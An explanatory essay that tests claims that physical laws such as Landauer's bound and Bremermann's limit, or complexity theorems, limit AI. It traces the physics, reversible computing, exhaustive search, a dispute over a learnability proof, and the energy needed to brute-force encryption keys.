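# How to judge arguments that physical limits settle questions about AI

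## From a law of physics to a claim about AI

A physical limit is a bound set by the laws of physics, which no engineering can overcome. For example, no signal can travel faster than light. Physicists began looking for limits of this kind on computers in the 1950s. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used the results to argue that AI cannot become very capable, that it cannot improve suddenly, or that nobody will be able to control or stop it. Some start from the heat that a computer must give off. Others start from Bremermann's limit, which is the maximum number of bits a given mass can process per second, or from computational irreducibility, which means that there is no faster way to find a process's outcome than to run it step by step.

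*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), a paper on AI and heat, contains a compact example. Erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Computing on a larger scale therefore takes more energy and gives off more heat. So a growing AI infrastructure needs a "proportionally vast and growing thermodynamic exhaust". The argument comes apart into four pieces:

- The law: erasing a bit releases at least a certain amount of heat, known as Landauer's bound.
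- The bridging assumptions, meaning the premises that connect the law to AI and are not themselves laws of physics. There are at least three here. AI systems will go on computing by erasing bits; more AI will mean proportionally more erasures; and the heat per erasure will not fall fast enough to make up for the growth.
- The headroom, meaning the factor between what present systems achieve and what the limit allows. The paper puts real waste heat "orders of magnitude" above the minimum, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten.
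- The conclusion about AI: its growth brings a vast and growing output of heat.

People who reject the conclusion above usually accept the physics and dispute one of the three assumptions or the size of the headroom. But it is hard to tell how much the conclusion depends on those assumptions without knowing exactly what the law covers, and Landauer's bound covers less than many people expect.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

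The bound comes from *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), by the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer. The simplest possible memory is a particle in a landscape of two valleys with a hill between them. The particle represents 0 when it is in the left valley and 1 when it is in the right. Resetting the memory means running a procedure that leaves the particle on the right, whichever side it started on.

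Someone who knew where the particle was could move it to the right with no net use of energy. If it was already there, they would leave it alone. If it was on the left, they would push it up the hill and recover the same energy as it rolled down the other side. But these are two different procedures, and a computer applies the same procedure regardless of the data. Landauer showed that, without friction, no single sequence of forces can reset the particle from both sides. The laws of mechanics work equally well backward, so a frictionless reset could also run in reverse. A particle at rest on the right would then have to end up sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right under the same forces, which is impossible because one starting point and one set of forces give one outcome. The reset therefore needs friction, which carries the difference between the two starting positions into the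 surroundings.

How much heat this takes is a matter of counting. The entropy of a physical system is S = k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely physical states open to it and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A particle that may be in either valley has twice as many states open to it as a particle that must be on the right. The reset halves W and so lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2, or about 0.693 k. By the second law of thermodynamics the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Hence, for each bit erased,

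Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the right-hand side is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, is therefore enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

The same reasoning covers any operation that merges several logical states into one. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. Landauer called such operations "logically irreversible", meaning that the input can't always be worked out from the output.

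*Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011), by the physicist Charles Bennett, argues that a procedure capable of merging two states takes the same energy even when only one of them could have occurred. This answers the objection that a running program has no entropy to get rid of because the program and its input fix every bit. When the hill between the two valleys comes down, the particle spreads into the extra space, and nobody collects the work that this expansion could have done. Squeezing the particle back into one valley then takes kT ln 2 of work, with no collected work to offset it.

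The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton raised a different objection to Landauer's principle, based on Maxwell's demon. The demon is an imaginary creature that seems to beat the second law of thermodynamics by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. Earman and Norton argued that the principle cannot explain why the demon fails, because the principle already depends on the second law. Bennett thought this was the best of the objections and largely accepted it. He considered the principle in a sense a restatement of the second law, but still a useful one. His concession does little harm to arguments about AI, since hardly anyone in those arguments doubts the second law.

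### The experimental test

The quantity of heat is so small that for half a century nobody could check the bound directly. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, did so by building a physical version of Landauer's two valleys. They suspended a glass bead two micrometres across in water and held it with a laser, which they switched between two nearby points ten thousand times a second. The switching laser acted on the bead like two wells with a barrier between them. At full laser power the barrier was more than eight times the thermal energy kT, high enough to keep the bead in one well for about 3,000 seconds on average.

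To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier over one second, moved the water cell so that drag pushed the bead toward the chosen well, and raised the barrier again. A camera recorded the bead's position 502 times a second. They calculated the heat released from the bead's path and the known force, typically averaging over more than 600 cycles. The average heat was well above the bound when they erased quickly, but it fell as they slowed the procedure and levelled off at kT ln 2. Single runs sometimes released less heat than the bound because random collisions with water molecules happened to push the bead the right way, but the average did not fall below it.

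*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015), a fuller account, reports that the heat extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure was 0.72 kT, against a predicted 0.693 kT. Each measured point had an uncertainty of about 0.15 kT. The excess heat shrank in inverse proportion to the duration of the push, from roughly 0.8 kT at ten seconds to 0.2 kT at forty.

About one run in twenty ended in the wrong well, and imperfect erasure has a lower minimum (about 0.49 kT at 95 per cent reliability). The team averaged only the runs that ended in the right well. This is an approximation, but two independent experiments later confirmed the result. The simple formula also has a known exception, which Landauer had set aside in 1961. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment with two unequal wells in which erasure took less work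 than kT ln 2. This doesn't violate the second law, because when one well is larger than the other, the reset also changes how many physical states the particle has within its well, and the entropy calculation has to include that change.

### Computing without erasing

In 1961 Landauer assumed that a useful computer has to discard information. His paper that year described gates that keep enough of their input to run backward, but he dismissed a machine built from them because it would fill up with records of intermediate results. Clearing those records would also erase information.

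Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed how a machine can compute without erasing information. The machine first carries out the computation while recording every step on a separate tape. It then copies the answer onto a blank tape, which destroys no information. Finally, it runs the original computation backward, using the record to reverse each step and blanking the record as it goes. At the end, the machine holds only the input and the answer. No step has merged two states into one, so Landauer's bound sets no minimum on the energy any step must dissipate. This method is called reversible computing, and it shows that the bound applies to erasure, not to computing as such. Landauer resisted this view for some months before accepting it, and wrote in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding* (1994) that the earlier assumption had been "quite incorrectly" made.

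The reversible machine takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary one, and the record needs one entry per step. Bennett showed how to shrink the record by splitting a job into segments and clearing the record after each. A job of n steps that uses s squares of working memory then needs roughly 2√(ns) squares of temporary storage. With a million steps and a hundred squares of working memory, that is 20,000 squares instead of a million, but the machine has to run every step twice forward and twice backward.

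Using less energy per step also makes the computer slower. Bennett's physical model was a chemical computer, which works much like the copying of DNA into RNA in living cells. Thermal motion jostles such a machine back and forth through its steps, and a small push makes it drift forward overall. As long as the energy used per step is well below kT, speed is proportional to that energy. A machine that uses a hundredth of kT per step runs at about a hundredth of its top speed, so it takes about a hundred of them to produce the same output in the same time.

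An experiment supports the principle here too. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reports a test in which experimenters moved electric charge through a resistor without destroying any known information, and lost much less energy than kT ln 2. In an ordinary chip, each switching event wastes the energy of a small stored charge. Reversible circuits return most of that energy to the power supply, but they are slower and more complicated, as Landauer noted. Michael Frank, a specialist at Sandia National Laboratory, expected good designs to have to find a "sweet spot" where the energy saved outweighs the extra operations and memory. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), the closest things to such a machine at the time were rudimentary systems like simple oscillators.

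The first bridging assumption in the opening argument, that AI systems compute by erasing bits, fairly describes the chips in use but does not follow from the physics.

### Two kinds of entropy, and what the second law covers

Thermodynamic entropy is a physical quantity tied to heat and temperature and measured in joules per kelvin. Suppose 1,200 joules of heat pass from a large block of metal at 400 kelvin to another at 300 kelvin. The hot block loses 1,200/400 = 3 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cold block gains 1,200/300 = 4, so the total rises by 1 joule per kelvin.

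Under the second law, the thermodynamic entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything outside it, does not decrease. Landauer wrote of a "closed system, e.g., a computer with its own batteries", where many textbooks would write "isolated". The two blocks inside perfect insulation are such a system. Heat never flows back on its own, which would lower their total entropy by 1. Part of a system can lose entropy, as the hot block did. A refrigerator lowers the entropy of its contents by passing more entropy to the kitchen. For a machine in contact with surroundings at temperature T, the equivalent rule is that the change in the machine's own entropy, plus the heat it releases divided by T, cannot be negative. The law holds on average, as the bead in the laser trap showed, but exceptions are too rare to matter for anything large enough to see.

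Short statements of the law tend to omit these conditions. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence gives the law as "entropy always increases" and compares the promise of a "superintelligence singularity" to that of a car that needs no fuel. Such a car would break the law. A data centre draws electricity and gives off heat like any other machine, so the comparison also needs the premise that some step on the way to superintelligence would lower entropy without raising it at least as much elsewhere. Lawrence has been working on a mathematical model that might supply the missing premise, but he describes the work as far from complete.

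Shannon entropy is a different quantity, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. In bits, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p. If a language model gives four possible next words a probability of one quarter each, the Shannon entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one word 97 per cent and the other three 1 per cent each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. No law of nature requires this number to rise, and training or a few more words of context can lower it.

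According to Takahashi and Hayashi's *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), each bit of Shannon entropy corresponds to k ln 2 of thermodynamic entropy, about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, when the probabilities range over the physical states of a system. The particle in two valleys meets that condition, which is where the ln 2 in Landauer's bound comes from. A distribution over next words doesn't meet it, because its probabilities are numbers that a chip has calculated. The heat from the chip depends on the operations it performed, not on how spread out the distribution is.

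It is easy to make unit errors when moving from a law of physics to a claim about AI. Landauer's 1961 paper describes a three-bit machine that maps eight equally likely states onto four, and gives the minimum heat as 1.18 kT. Redoing the calculation gives an entropy drop of 1.19 bits, which corresponds to 0.82 kT of heat. The printed figure appears to be the number of bits without the factor of ln 2 needed to convert it to units of kT.

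Even where the conversion holds, the result depends on which steps are counted. Takahashi and Hayashi show that a system can store any number of bits about its environment while releasing arbitrarily little heat, provided that it receives blank memory from outside and the calculation omits the heat released in blanking it. The bound applies again once the calculation covers the full cycle, including resetting the memory for its next use.

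### Limits in principle and limits of present machines

Landauer's bound is a limit in principle that applies to anything that erases bits, in any material, so no engineering can lower it. Cooling a chip to 3 kelvin, for instance, cuts the minimum energy per erasure by a factor of a hundred, but even a perfect refrigerator needs work to pump that heat back up to room temperature, which brings the total back to the room-temperature value of kT ln 2.

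A limit of present engineering applies to only one way of building a device, but people have often mistaken such limits for limits set by physical law. Landauer listed several cases from this field and concluded that "all of the first answers have been misleading." In the 1950s it seemed obvious that every logical step must dissipate about kT of energy. The physicists Léon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor calculated the energy needed to locate a molecule by bouncing a photon off it, and for decades others took this as the minimum for any measurement. Nobody had shown that every other method needed at least as much energy, and some turned out to need less. The second law was sound throughout, but people had treated the energy needed by one method as the minimum for all of them.

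Real computers give off far more heat than the bound requires. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, attributes this to keeping memory stable, synchronising and cleaning up signals, and switching fast. Bérut and colleagues put the silicon circuits of 2012 about a thousand times above the bound per logical operation. They expected chips to close the gap within a couple of decades, and one of them, Eric Lutz, told Philip Ball (2012) that "engineers will soon have to face that". Fourteen years later, Takahashi and Hayashi still describe the Landauer scale as far beyond current hardware.

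*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* grants that real waste heat is orders of magnitude above the minimum set by Landauer's bound. If so, nearly all the heat that AI produces today comes from the way people build chips. Whether that heat grows depends on how fast demand for computing rises and how fast engineers cut the energy each operation takes. Landauer's bound determines neither rate, and it won't limit efficiency gains until chips are much closer to the minimum.

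## Bremermann's limit and the impossibility of trying everything

Unlike Landauer's bound on heat, Bremermann's limit is about speed. Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, asked how many bits a computer of a given mass could process per second if engineering were no obstacle. His answer is far more than any machine can process, but tiny compared with the number of possible chess games. Anyone who thinks intelligence means searching through possibilities can use that comparison to argue that AI must fail.

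### From mass to bits per second

Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, started from the fact that a computer has to represent information physically. Suppose it uses energy to do so, with an empty component standing for 0 and a component holding an amount of energy ΔE standing for 1. A machine with total energy E can then hold at most E/ΔE bits. A smaller ΔE would allow more bits, but the machine also has to read them, and Bremermann took quantum theory to make fine distinctions slow. In the form of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle that he used, telling apart two energies that differ by ΔE takes a time Δt of at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. In that time the machine can read no more than EΔt/h bits. The most energy a machine of mass m could devote to the task is mc², the energy equivalent of its entire mass. Hence

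bits per second ≤ mc²/h.

For one kilogram, the limit is 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules divided by 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Bremermann worked in grams and rounded up to 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram. The mass includes the power supply, and a bit counts as processed whenever it passes through a channel inside the machine, for example from the memory to the arithmetic unit.

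He then imagined a computer with the mass of the Earth (under 6 × 10²⁷ grams) running for the age of the Earth, which he put at no more than 10¹⁰ years of about 3 × 10⁷ seconds each. Such a computer could process fewer than 10⁹³ bits. Bremermann coined the word "transcomputational" for problems that need more processing than this.

An AI chip that performs 10¹⁶ operations a second is more than thirty orders of magnitude below the limit for a kilogram of matter.

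Bremermann called his result a conjecture and admitted that his argument did not cover every complication. In 1998 the physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a related theorem. A quantum system with average energy E above its minimum needs at least h/4E to change into a state that a measurement could distinguish from the old one with certainty. One kilogram could therefore make at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ such changes per second, four times Bremermann's figure. Treating this as a limit on computation further assumes that every step needs such a change. In 2017 the physicist Stephen Jordan described quantum systems whose steps become arbitrarily fast relative to their energy as the computation gets longer. On Jordan's account, a speed limit needs extra premises, such as a cap on how densely information can be packed. Bremermann's limit is therefore less well supported than Landauer's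 bound.

The exact limit hardly matters for arguments about search. Checking every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ trials, so a limit of 10⁹³, or about 2³⁰⁹, allows at most about 309 choices. If the true limit were a million times higher, exhaustive search could handle only 20 more. If it were as low as 10³⁰, roughly what a leading supercomputer could do in 30,000 years, exhaustive search could still handle nearly 100. The physical limit determines exactly where exhaustive search becomes impossible, but because each added choice doubles the number of trials, that point comes early on any plausible figure.

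### What Bremermann concluded

Bremermann's examples were chess, with about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, and a picture of 100 by 100 black or white cells, with about 10³⁰⁰⁰ patterns. Theorem proving and problem solving also lead to trees of options that grow exponentially. He concluded that speed alone would not overcome the difficulties researchers were having in these fields. For problems in principle, he wrote, "present day computers are about as fast as they ever will be".

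That remark has held up well for exhaustive search. The fastest computers of 1962 carried out around a million instructions a second, and the fastest today manage more than 10¹⁸ operations. This trillionfold gain lets an exhaustive search cover only about 40 more yes-or-no choices in the same time. The same gain transformed every task whose computation grows more slowly, including the training of neural networks, so the remark would be badly wrong as a forecast of what computers could do. Bremermann did not make that forecast. He expected faster machines to be "a great help" and called for tricks, refinements and a theory of heuristics, meaning rules that discard unpromising options without examining them.

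Most of Bremermann's paper is about evolution, which finds good solutions in a transcomputational space. If an organism has 10,000 genes with two variants each, there are about 10³⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and evolution cannot have tried them all. Bremermann wanted to know how it works without doing so. Changing one gene at a time and keeping the improvements tends to get stuck. In his smallest example there are two genes, and fitness is ½ when neither has changed, 0 when one has changed and 1 when both have. Either change alone lowers fitness, so the process stays at ½. He suspected that sexual reproduction helps populations out of such traps, and tested the idea by "mating" candidate solutions on a computer. This worked on optimisation problems with up to four variables but stalled at eight. Programmers now use the same basic idea in genetic algorithms.

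Bremermann noted that his limit also applies to living things. If so, all the information processing in the history of life on Earth comes to less than 10⁹³ bits, and it produced the human brain. Human-level intelligence may be hard to create for other reasons, but at least one route to it was not transcomputational.

In the 1960s, W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that a complete analysis of a large system would exceed Bremermann's limit, so anyone who studies complex systems has to become an expert in simplifying them. In human vision, for example, about a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Even if each fibre had only two states, the number of possible patterns would have some 300,000 digits. People recognise faces without effort even though no brain could go through all those patterns.

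### Circuits and chess

Testing a circuit with 309 binary inputs on every combination would take 2³⁰⁹ trials, just over 10⁹³. One circuit of this size adds two 154-digit binary numbers and an initial carry, and signals whether the sum overflows. It can consist of 154 identical stages, each of which takes one digit from each number and the carry from the stage before. Each stage has three inputs and so eight cases. An engineer can check all eight cases for every stage, 1,232 in total, and confirm that the stages are wired in the right order. If both checks pass, the whole circuit must be correct, for the same reason that long addition works on paper. This proves that it gives the right output for all 2³⁰⁹ combinations, though nobody has tried more than a tiny fraction of them.

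For less regular circuits, engineers often use programs called SAT solvers, which look for an input on which the circuit would disagree with its specification and can rule out huge blocks of inputs in one step. This is not guaranteed to be quick for every circuit, but it is quick enough for many of the circuits people build.

Chess is different because programs can play well without finding the perfect answer. They look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate who is winning in the positions they reach. They also skip lines that cannot affect the decision. If a program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that an alternative loses the queen to one reply, it can drop the alternative without examining the other replies. With 35 legal moves in each position, there are about 3 × 10¹⁵ sequences of ten moves. If the program examines the best moves first, this pruning cuts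 the number to about 10⁸ without changing the move it chooses. A computer beat the world champion in a match in 1997, and today's programs play far better than any human.

Even the claim that perfect chess is transcomputational depends on whether one counts sequences of moves or positions. Many sequences lead to the same position, and there are only about 10⁴⁵ legal positions. Programs have already solved endings with up to seven pieces by working backward from finished games and handling each position once. Doing that for the full game is hopeless in practice, but it would not obviously require processing more than 10⁹³ bits.

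In *Transcomputational Problems* (2015), the computer scientists Lipton and Regan sort these ways around the limit by whether they change the algorithm, the kind of answer that counts, or the problem. Modern tests for whether a number is prime change the algorithm. A 300-digit number has about 10¹⁵⁰ candidate divisors up to its square root, but these tests determine whether it is prime within seconds without trying them.

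The pseudonymous essayist Gwern extends this reply to arguments from computational complexity, the study of how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with its size. These arguments hold that most interesting problems are so hard that more intelligence would bring little benefit. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that the theorems behind them usually concern the worst case, an exact answer and a fully general method, while a working system can often do without all three. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. Researchers have nevertheless found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, where the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. For a tour of 1.9 million places around the world, they found a route within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length.

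Gwern also points out that these theorems leave out constant factors, so two systems under the same limit can differ enormously in speed. The theorems apply to people as much as to machines. The essay quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who remarks that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better imperfect heuristics than the ones humans got from evolution, not efficient solutions to every hard problem.

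This is a good reply to anyone who moves straight from "the space is vast" to "AI cannot do it", but it doesn't show that a shortcut exists for any particular problem. Complexity theory rules out certain kinds of shortcuts, sometimes even for surprisingly small problems. Lipton and Regan cite Larry Stockmeyer's proof about a class of logical formulas that fit into 640 characters. Any circuit that decides all of them must have more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. They note that a small program might still solve every such formula that anyone is likely to write down.

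### The claim that human-like AI cannot be learned

Proving that no efficient method exists for the relevant problem would give a sceptic a stronger argument than counting possibilities. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove this for learning human-like behaviour from data. Its argument uses no physics, but like the argument from Bremermann's limit, it uses mathematics to argue that finite resources are not enough to produce AI.

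They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions:

- Human behaviour comes from some computation, so a program that imitates it exists.
- The engineer can draw error-free examples, each pairing a situation (a string of n bits) with something a human might do in it.
- Any learning method is allowed, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- The finished program must fit within a given size K.

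The standard for success is very low. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of human-like ones in situation s, a program that picks at random succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|. The learned program A has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The learning method doesn't even have to find such a program every time, provided that its chance of doing so is also not negligible in this sense.

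Van Rooij and colleagues' result, which they call the Ingenia Theorem, is that no tractable method can meet this standard. A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The proof links the task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, someone receives example inputs labelled 0 or 1 and is promised that either a small, efficient program predicts every label perfectly or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. They must then say which is true.

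It looks easy, but Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), proved a hardness result for learning programs from which its difficulty follows. The problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for a huge family of problems that most experts believe have none. (This belief is the famous conjecture that P ≠ NP, in a version that allows for randomness.)

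Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, a perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so the learning method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that AI systems made in the next few decades will be at best "decoys", wrong in exponentially many situations however good they look. They also conclude that claims of inevitable human-level AI are false.

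In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found that the task is described as having examples from human behaviour, while the proof allows examples from any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn every pattern of that kind. Computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are hard to learn. The theorem does not establish whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

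Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Nothing in the proof has to change, so it would also show that no efficient method can learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. The same substitution works for the task of telling whether an image is brighter or darker than a certain average, which stays easy however large the image is. This second example addresses the objection that ImageNet is a fixed collection, while the theorem concerns what happens as situations get more complex.

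Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions don't help the argument either. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers face a harder task, which would make the paper's result a lower bound on the real difficulty. Perfect data and a low standard do make Dr. Ingenia's task easier, but having to handle any distribution makes it harder, and nobody has shown that the task is easier overall.

A better version of the proof might start from the fact that people can follow algorithms with pen and paper, including ones whose outputs are practically impossible to predict, such as encryption with a secret key. Some human behaviour may therefore be unlearnable from its inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy replies that this would not be an interesting failure, since nobody expects an AI to guess the output of a code whose key it has never seen. A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like"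 and would have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. Networks designed for images learn them well because their structure suits images. Perhaps no bias suits human cognition as a whole, but nobody has proved this, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite.

Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, treat the theorem as established and do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. They write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* (2026), van Rooij adds that companies would not get close even with astronomical resources. The paper comes closest to answering Guerzhoy in a footnote, which allows that AI may predict human performance on well-defined tasks but not across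 all domains. That distinction doesn't answer the objection, because the proof does not use the generality of human thought. The proof would need some property of human behaviour that makes it as hard to learn as the worst-case distributions, and the theorem does not provide one.

### A proof that no enumeration could find

Theorem proving was one of Bremermann's own examples, and it provided a severe test in November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, and it was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct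 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which also covered a later version of 76,000 lines.

Even if each line of the shorter version offered only two choices, far fewer than it really does, the number of possible texts of that length would have almost 23,000 digits, while Bremermann's total has 94. For the original version, the number would have about five million digits. A much shorter proof might exist, and a program that went through all possible texts in order of length would find the shortest one first. But a computer the size of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit for the age of the Earth, could search only texts of up to around 309 binary choices, or roughly forty characters of plain text.

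So Bremermann was right that speed alone would not solve problems like this one, and neither Alpöge nor Claude found the proof by trying every possibility. But it doesn't follow that the problem was out of reach. That conclusion needs the bridging assumption that exhaustive search is the only method, or at least that nothing much better exists, and no law of physics implies this. The proof doesn't contradict the mathematics of the Ingenia Theorem either, since finding one proof is not the same as learning every possible pattern. It does show that we can learn little about a particular problem from a hardness result for its whole class.

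For some problems the assumption looks much safer. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity blog, June 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow observed that AI and other advances were delivering most of the benefits people had hoped for from a proof that P = NP, while cryptographic codes remained unbreakable. Code designers choose problems that they hope have no structure a clever method could exploit, so that an attacker can do no better than try one key after another.

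## The energy needed to guess an encryption key

Trying one key after another takes energy, and Landauer's bound seems to set a minimum on how much. This argument is usually made about symmetric ciphers, which use the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. The most widely used is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), whose keys are 128, 192 or 256 bits long. There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, different 256-bit keys. If someone picks one at random and the cipher gives no hint that a guess was close, each wrong guess rules out only one key. So intelligence doesn't seem to help with the search, and physics appears to rule out trying every key.

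### Counting with the energy of the Sun

Bruce Schneier (2009), in *The Doghouse*, reprinted the best-known version of this argument from his 1996 textbook *Applied Cryptography* while mocking a company that sold 49,152-bit keys. His imaginary computer only counts through the keys, without testing them. Schneier took the minimum energy for changing one bit to be kT and used 3.2 kelvin, his figure for the temperature of the universe, because a colder computer would need a refrigerator. That gives 4.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per change. The Sun gives off about 1.21 × 10³⁴ joules a year, enough for 2.7 × 10⁵⁶ changes, which would run a 187-bit counter through all its values. Collecting all the Sun's energy for 32 years would add five bits, and the energy of a supernova would be enough for a 219-bit counter. Schneier concluded that nobody could search through all 256-bit keys as long as computers are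 made of matter and take up space.

The arithmetic is right to within about a bit. Landauer's bound is kT ln 2, not kT, which lowers the energy per erasure to 3.1 × 10⁻²³ joules and lengthens the one-year counter to 188 bits. The supernova should reach 220 bits even on Schneier's own figures. Both corrected figures are still far below 256 bits. At the corrected energy per erasure, 2²⁵⁶ erasures need 3.5 × 10⁵⁴ joules, as much as thirty billion Suns give off in their ten-billion-year lives. That is roughly the light of the whole Milky Way over the same period, so the remark about matter and space is an exaggeration, but the energy needed is still far beyond any attacker's reach.

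Bremermann's limit rules out exhaustive search for 512-bit keys but not for 256-bit ones, as Adam Goucher pointed out on a cryptography mailing list. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at that limit, could process 2²⁵⁶ bits in under two and a half minutes. The argument that a 256-bit key can't be found by exhaustive search therefore depends entirely on the energy needed per key.

Schneier made a more serious mistake here, because he counted the energy for changing a bit, while Landauer's bound applies to erasing one. A counter that moves from 6 to 7 erases nothing, since anyone who sees the 7 knows that the previous number was 6. Ian Goldberg (2001) objected on another mailing list that the explanation "isn't correct", and pointed to reversible computing. The argument works if we assume that the computer erases at least one bit for every key it tries, and every computer in use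 today erases far more than that.

### Shorter keys and real computers

With one erasure per key at room temperature, the minimum energy depends on the length of the key as follows.

| Key length | Number of keys | Minimum energy | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0002 joules | Lifting an apple by a fifth of a millimetre |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.8 × 10¹⁷ joules | About 270 terawatt-hours of electricity |
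| 192 bits | 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ | 1.8 × 10³⁷ joules | The Sun's output over 1,500 years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules | The Sun's output over 3 × 10²² years |

Keys of 56 bits were standard until the late 1990s. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found one by exhaustive search in less than three days.

Landauer's bound does not rule out guessing a 128-bit key, and AES with 128-bit keys is in everyday use. The table's minimum for trying every 128-bit key is 270 terawatt-hours, well below the roughly 485 terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency estimated the world's data centres used in 2025. On average, the search finds the right key halfway through, which halves the energy needed.

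Nobody can carry out such a search today because testing a key takes far more than one erasure. The computer has to run the cipher with each candidate key and check whether the result makes sense. With a 128-bit key, AES mixes the data in ten rounds, which involve thousands of logic gates, and each gate gives off far more heat than the minimum.

Bitcoin mining gives an idea of how much energy a key trial takes in practice. Miners repeatedly run a scrambling function, called a hash, on chips that do nothing else, and one hash is very roughly as much work as one key trial. Goucher estimated in 2021 that all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface, 89 petawatts, could power about 10²⁷ hashes a second on the hardware of the time. That is 9 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per hash, some 30 billion times the minimum for one erasure. At that rate, a planet covered in solar panels would need about 11,000 years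 to try every 128-bit key. Goucher took chips to be a factor of a thousand away from Landauer's bound, and closing that gap would cut the search to 11 years.

The gap between the energy computers use and the physical minimum is mainly what protects a 128-bit key from exhaustive search, and engineers can narrow that gap. A 256-bit key would be safe without it, as long as the search requires erasing at least one bit per key.

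### What else has to be true

Several bridging assumptions stand between the figures in the table and the claim that nobody can read the message:

- The computer erases information with every trial.
- It is an ordinary computer and not a quantum one.
- Someone chose the key at random. If software makes a 256-bit key from a password of eight lowercase letters, there are only about 2 × 10¹¹ keys to try, which would take less than 20 joules at Goucher's cost per hash. (Good software makes each guess deliberately slow for this reason.)
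- The cipher has no flaw that lets an attacker discard many keys at once. Schneier noted that the whole point of studying ciphers is to find such shortcuts.
- The attacker has to search for the key. Many systems send an AES key along with the message, locked by a second cipher, and whoever breaks the second cipher gets the AES key without guessing.
- Nobody steals the key or tricks its owner into giving it away. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, cites IBM's finding that human error causes most data breaches.

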